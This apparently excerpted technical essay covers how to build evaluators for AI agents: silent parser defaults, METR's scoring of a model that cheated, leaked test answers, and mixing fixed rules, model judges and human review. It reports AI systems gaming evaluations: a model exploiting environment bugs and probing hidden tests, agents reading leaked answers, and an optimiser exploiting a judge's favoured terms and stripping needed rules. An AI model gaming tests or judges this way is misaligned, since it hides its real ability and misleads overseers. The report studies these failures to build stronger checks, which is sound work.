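In one case, a model rated collections of code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then produced text without any ratings, and the program that read its replies silently entered a 3 for every missing one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the selection step chose the broken instructions.

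A judge that always answers 3 can score well because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4, its average error is 0.67, even though its answers provide no information about the code it is rating. The fault was in a line of ordinary deterministic code that nobody had thought of as part of the measurement. A parser that returned "cannot judge" would have exposed the broken judge at once.

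Silent defaults are easy to introduce. According to the UK AI Security Institute, when Inspect combines scores, it counts any text score it doesn't recognise, such as "pass", as 0.0 unless the programmer supplies a converter.

Another default in Wahi's systems, in a script that imported human reviewers' decisions, did more damage. When a certain text marker was missing, the script recorded the contract clause as acceptable, and so it mislabelled an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the evaluator counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions to fix the supposed error.

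A fixed threshold also rejected good work. To check whether an agent had quoted the right part of a contract, the evaluator compared the agent's words, A, with the reference passage, B:

overlap = (words in both A and B) / (words in either A or B)

An extract passed if the overlap was at least 0.5. If the reference passage has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and the extract fails. Human readers considered such extracts correct, and the reviewers often shortened passages in the same way.

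The model judges were no safer against optimisation. One judge favoured certain terms, and an optimiser exploited this by putting them into a standard opening for every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent got no better at finding defects. Four rounds of rewriting another judge's scoring guide brought no clear gain either.

Wahi responded by letting mechanical checks reject a proposed change even when the model reviewing it approves. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirm that the prompt still has a valid form and asks for the same output. A change that passes both the checks and the model's review stays only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

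Over about 50 rounds, the system stopped or reversed 13 changes. Wahi credits deterministic gates with catching all of them, but six had passed the mechanical checks and the model reviewer, and were caught only when the system reran the test cases. One of these six changes cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. In some test sets a model judge helps decide the pass rate, so such rejections may not be purely mechanical. The 13 also include the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

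Two other rejections came from a versioning fault. The optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round, but the mechanical check, written in a separate file, allowed one, so the optimiser could follow its instructions exactly and still fail the check. Generating both the instructions and the check from the same numbered rule file would prevent this.

All this comes from one author's report on private systems that nobody else can inspect. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, all the models came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run. Wahi also warns against using the report to infer how common each failure is. The report is good evidence that such failures happen in practice, but weak evidence that the mechanical checks prevent them.

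### One set of runs, three time horizons

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the choice of scoring rule mattered far more than whether the rule gave repeatable results. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate of Sol's 50 per cent time horizon depends on how METR treats the cheating runs.

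| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Once reviewers have labelled the cheating runs, code can apply any of these rules with perfect repeatability, but the highest estimate is still at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Under the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of both.

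Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a defect. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI shared from other tests.

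A safety evaluator should report cheating as a separate verdict. Suppose 100 runs contain 40 honest successes, 30 failures and 30 cases of cheating. The success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the team discards those runs, and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate each of these rates, as well as the 30 per cent cheating rate, which may be the figure a safety reviewer most wants.

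The labels are uncertain. According to METR's tracking page, models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The article connects cheating with training that rewards automatically checkable outcomes, but the rates alone don't show how much that training contributes.

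### Secret tests, changing tests and outside checks

Keeping test cases secret prevents people from tuning a system to them, but information about the cases sometimes leaks. Some of Sol's intermediate submissions were built to reveal information about the hidden tests. In Wahi's early runs, agents found answers left in their working folders and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1 per cent.

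Wahi discovered the leak because the agents passed a case, one of the 47, with a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases and investigates any perfect score. This method can detect a leak even if nobody knows how it happened, but it would not catch an agent that deliberately failed the planted case.

Secret cases also become less useful with repeated use, because each score that guides a change reveals a little about them. Wahi therefore reports only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases, not individual failures. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the optimiser has probably overfitted to the training cases. On Wahi's largest set, the training score rose by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out score by 10.5, but there were only 19 held-out cases, so the held-out gain amounts to two cases.

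Changing the tests regularly limits how far systems can be optimised against them. It is usually better to replace the cases and keep the rule, because every new rule starts a new series of results. Even new cases can shift the results, as METR's did, so the old and new sets should be run side by side for at least one round of testing.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. Wahi doesn't publish the phrases that one mechanical check looks for, because the list would show how to avoid them, but without it they can't tell whether the check is any good. METR's evaluation of Sol relied partly on confidential information, so OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

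Published data make it possible to check results. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, because the necessary data weren't available.

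A team can keep its test cases secret and still let others verify them later. Before testing, it adds a long random string to the cases, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a hash of the result. When it retires the cases, it releases them with the string, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones it used. Until then, an outside auditor can inspect them in confidence.

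The retailer can't keep the customer-data rule secret, because the agent has to follow it and the supplier has to be able to dispute a verdict. But it can withhold a set of test tasks and a freshly labelled sample of runs from everyone who tunes the agent. If violations become less frequent in the runs used for tuning but not in the withheld ones, the team should check for another way around the rule, like the shared links, before it reports an improvement.

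## Combining fixed rules with models and human reviewers

A team that uses both fixed rules and a model judge has to decide which one sets the verdict for each record and what to do when their verdicts differ. This choice affects the error rates and determines how many verdicts can change when the team re-scores the same records.

### Rules first, and a model for the rest

The cheapest arrangement sends a record to the model only if the rules can't settle it. Suppose rules settle 8,000 of 10,000 records, and a model with a flip rate of 5 per cent judges the other 2,000. On a re-run, about 100 verdicts change, or 1 per cent, compared with 500 if the model judged everything. The real number is probably higher, because the remaining records are the hard ones and flips are concentrated on close calls. If the flip rate on those records were 15 per cent, 300 verdicts would change.

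How much the rules can settle depends on their form. A search for forbidden phrases can confirm a violation but can't rule one out, since the agent may have worded it differently. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, searches for phrases such as "you have" followed by a medical condition, then gives the subtler cases to a model. The phrase search alone catches 60 to 70 per cent of violations, and using it first cuts model calls by about 40 per cent. A team whose agent rarely breaks the rules would avoid far fewer model calls, because the search would find nothing in almost every record. The customer-data rule avoids this problem because its code can confirm compliance as well as detect a violation.

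*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of scoring that combines fixed rules with a model. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and short Python programs check most of the steps. In 51 tasks (29 per cent), the evaluator also uses a model, but only as a fallback after trying keyword matches. Xu and colleagues say that concerns about model judges "should be dismissed", but they cite earlier work for the judges' precision and give no error rate of their own.

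Their scoring also gives the agent full credit when its final product is sound but the evaluator misjudged an intermediate step. A safety team shouldn't copy this, because the steps are what matter for a rule like the retailer's.

### Either may flag, or both must

Suppose the rules again catch 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of acceptable runs, while the model catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent, and that their errors are independent. If a flag from either is enough, the pair misses a violation only when both miss it, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so it catches 94 per cent. An acceptable run avoids both false alarms with probability 0.995 × 0.97 = 0.965, so the pair wrongly flags about 3.5 per cent of acceptable runs. For 10,000 runs with a violation rate of 2 per cent, the results are as follows.

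| Arrangement | Violations caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 140 | 49 | 26% |
| Model alone | 160 | 294 | 65% |
| Either may flag | 188 | 342 | 64% |
| Both must flag | 112 | 1 or 2 | 1% |

Letting either evaluator raise a flag makes sense when a missed violation would do serious harm and someone has time to read the flags. Requiring both to flag suits automatic penalties, such as suspending the agent, but it misses 88 of the 200 violations.

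The two arrangements also differ in how repeatable they are. If either the rules or the model can flag a run, the model has to judge all 9,811 runs that the rules pass, so nearly every verdict can change on a re-run. If both must flag it, the model only has to judge the 189 runs that the rules flag, so only those verdicts can change.

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tested adding a model to rules that check an agent's actions before they happen. The model, DeepSeek-V3, reviewed every action the rules had not already blocked, and the stricter verdict applied. The published rates imply that, on 630 test actions, missed dangerous actions fell from 22 to 1 out of 344, while false alarms rose from 4 to 9 out of 188 safe actions. The model tended to flag routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, apparently because it lacked information about the project's policies.

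In a pilot on a second set of 300 actions, Yang consulted the model only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in misses, with about 30 per cent of the extra false alarms. Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, and added rules to catch actions that earlier versions had missed, so the figures probably overstate how well the rules perform.

Evaluators that return scores need a different way of combining them. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, takes a weighted average of a rule score and a model's score in some of its tasks. With equal weights, a run that scores 0 on the rules and 0.9 with the judge gets 0.45, so good manners can partly make up for a violation. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, prevent this by multiplying:

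score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

where α and β add up to 1. If the agent does anything that one of the 125 forbidden-action rules covers, safety is 0 and so is the whole score. Wahi's mechanical checks similarly overrule the reviewing model. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, a plain model judge missed 44 per cent of the safety violations that their combined method detected. Violations that the combined method itself missed don't appear in that figure.

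### Shared blind spots

The 94 per cent depends on the model catching 80 per cent of the violations that the rules miss. In general,

share caught = r + (1 − r) × m

where r is the share that the rules catch and m is the share of the rules' misses that the model catches. If m is 0.5, the pair catches 85 per cent. In the worst case, everything the model misses is also something the rules miss, and the pair catches 80 per cent, no more than the model alone. Rules and models often miss the same violations because they read the same record. If the recorder doesn't log uploads, neither can detect a file that left that way.

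Fixed rules and model judges can also miss very different errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs by agents in a simulated health-records system and planted one clinical error in each of 416 copies. A rule-based checker caught 71 per cent of the errors, and a majority vote of six model judges caught 87 per cent. Together they caught 97 per cent, about what would be expected if the two methods missed errors independently.

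| Planted error | Cases | Caught by rules | Caught by majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Claimed an action it never took | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Ignored a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
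| Misreported a value | 60 | 70% | 35% |

About a dozen errors escaped both the rules and the judges. These must all be misreported values, because one or the other caught every error of the other kinds. A builder could use such a table to decide what to add next, which here would be a stricter comparison of reported values with the record. The study can't show how many false alarms the combination raises, because it included correct runs only if they passed the checker.

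Adding more model judges usually helps less than adding a different kind of evaluator. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two judges on a panel of nine. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

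### Rules that a model drafts

A model can also help write the rules and then take no part in the verdicts. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses this method to test web agents on old and new designs of three websites. Fixed rules score 229 of its 231 goals. The other two need a subjective comparison, so GPT-5.1 judges them.

For each goal, a model drafted a rule, three correct answers and three wrong answers that were nearly right. A second model looked for answers that the rule would wrongly accept or reject, and the rule was repaired to handle them. A program then confirmed that the rule accepted the correct answers and rejected both the near misses and the correct answers to other goals. The researchers reviewed the cases this process flagged. Five reference answers were wrong and were corrected.

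This arrangement fits when the facts are in the record but writing the rules by hand would take too long. The evaluators in AgentRewind, for instance, needed about 49 lines of code per criterion. The approved rules can still contain mistakes that the models and reviewers both missed, so the policy's owner should read every draft safety rule, not only the flagged ones.

### Agreement is not accuracy

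Ishmam and Marino report that their rules agreed with the GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87 per cent of the runs by the agent that produced their training data, which corresponds to one disagreement in 768 runs. But the judge had passed 757 of those runs, so a rule that passed everything would have agreed with it 98.6 per cent of the time. Only the 11 runs that the judge failed tested whether the rules could recognise a failure. If the one disagreement was over one of those 11, the rules missed 9 per cent of the failures.

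The rules and the judge also relied on the same reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, both can reject a correct run and still agree. Ishmam and Marino therefore compared the judge with people, who agreed with it on 98.5 per cent of 200 runs.

High agreement between a rule and a judge is even weaker evidence that either is correct when violations are rare, because two evaluators that pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. A team that combines evaluators therefore still needs independently labelled samples, just as it would for a single evaluator.

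### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreements are still a good way to choose which runs people should read. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the rules and the model disagree on about 416, of which 76 are violations. If reviewers read all 416 and make no mistakes, the team catches 188 violations with one or two false alarms. At five minutes a run, that takes about 35 hours. But the reviewers never see the 12 violations that both evaluators missed, so they should also read a random sample of the runs that both passed.

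A model's safety flags are worth reviewing even when no rule contradicts them. For *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, people checked a sample of verdicts by a GPT-6.1 Sol judge. The judge matched the human consensus 89.9 per cent of the time overall. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The sample of fails is small, but a team that acted on all of them without review would have been wrong in seven cases.

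Human reviewers also disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students judged whether each run had succeeded. Pairs of them agreed 88.4 per cent of the time, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. A safety team should store the settled decision in the record with its date, so that re-scoring uses it, and keep the original verdicts so that it can measure each evaluator's errors.

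### Cost and delay per verdict

In Yang's tests on the 300 actions, the rules took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action and DeepSeek-V3 took 1,345 milliseconds, almost 800 times as long. *MCAIR* (2026) found that a model judge took one to three seconds on average. Its judges used about 1,160 tokens per run when they read only the final answer, and about 5,000 to 5,500 when they read everything the agent did.

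Prices change quickly, but when Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, a call with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost $0.024. At that price, judging 100,000 runs once each would cost $2,400. Rules as fast as Yang's would finish the same runs in about three minutes on one machine.

A delay of a second or two hardly matters when a team judges stored records. It matters more if the evaluator has to approve each action in advance, because a run with 20 tool calls would take about half a minute longer. On the 630 actions, Yang's combined system had a median delay of only 8.6 milliseconds, because the rules blocked more than half of the actions without calling the model. Each call to the model took about 1.6 seconds. The median therefore understates the delay in ordinary use, where most actions are safe and almost every one would have to wait for the model.

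### The customer-data rule as a full design

The retailer can now divide the work on its rule as follows. The last column gives assumed figures for the 10,000 runs in June.

| Question | What or who decides | Work in June |
|---|---|---|
| Did a file or link go outside without a valid approval? | Code, version 4 of the rule | 10,000 runs, of which 9,700 need nothing more |
| Did the file hold customer data? | A model, asked five times, with every answer stored | 300 files, 1,500 calls |
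| What if the five answers differ? | The privacy officer, in a dated entry | 30 files |
| Is the violation real? | The privacy officer, before the company acts on it | 135 runs |
| Did the agent type customer data into a message? | A model, as a warning only | 10,000 runs |

The code runs first to find the files that need a label, and again after the labels are recorded. Re-scoring with stored labels changes no verdicts. If the retailer discarded the labels and asked the model once about each file, a 5 per cent flip rate would change about 15 of the 300 labels, affecting at most 0.15 per cent of all runs.

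If the model's service is down, the label stays missing and the verdict is "cannot judge". Yang's system returns "review" when it can't reach its model. An approval that reads "send them the usual" also gets "cannot judge" until the privacy officer adds the manager's explanation.

At the speeds and prices above, the code takes less than 20 seconds for the month, and the 1,500 labelling calls cost about $36. The privacy officer's 165 decisions take almost 14 hours at five minutes each, so better labels would save the retailer more than a cheaper model would.

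Version 4 doesn't cover customer data typed into a message, so the retailer has a model flag it. The model's warnings should stay out of the violation count, because the model can judge the same message differently on a second run, and counting them would make June hard to compare with earlier months. If the privacy officer confirms several warnings of the same kind, such as pasted lists of names and addresses, the model can draft a rule for them. Once the policy's owner approves the rule, it becomes part of version 5, and the retailer can apply it to the stored records.

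The monthly report should keep these results apart:

- violations that rest on a unanimous model label, and those that rest on the privacy officer's decision
- violations that the officer overturned
- runs that the evaluator could not judge
- warnings about messages, with the number that the officer confirmed
- missed violations and false alarms in the latest labelled sample.

Studies treat unresolved cases differently. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also uses code for directly verifiable violations and a model where interpretation is necessary. It excludes unresolved runs from its violation rate and tracks coverage separately. The resulting rate is representative only if violations are as common in unresolved runs as in the others. The retailer has no reason to assume this, because an unclear approval may itself be a sign of carelessness. It should therefore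 report a range instead of a single rate.
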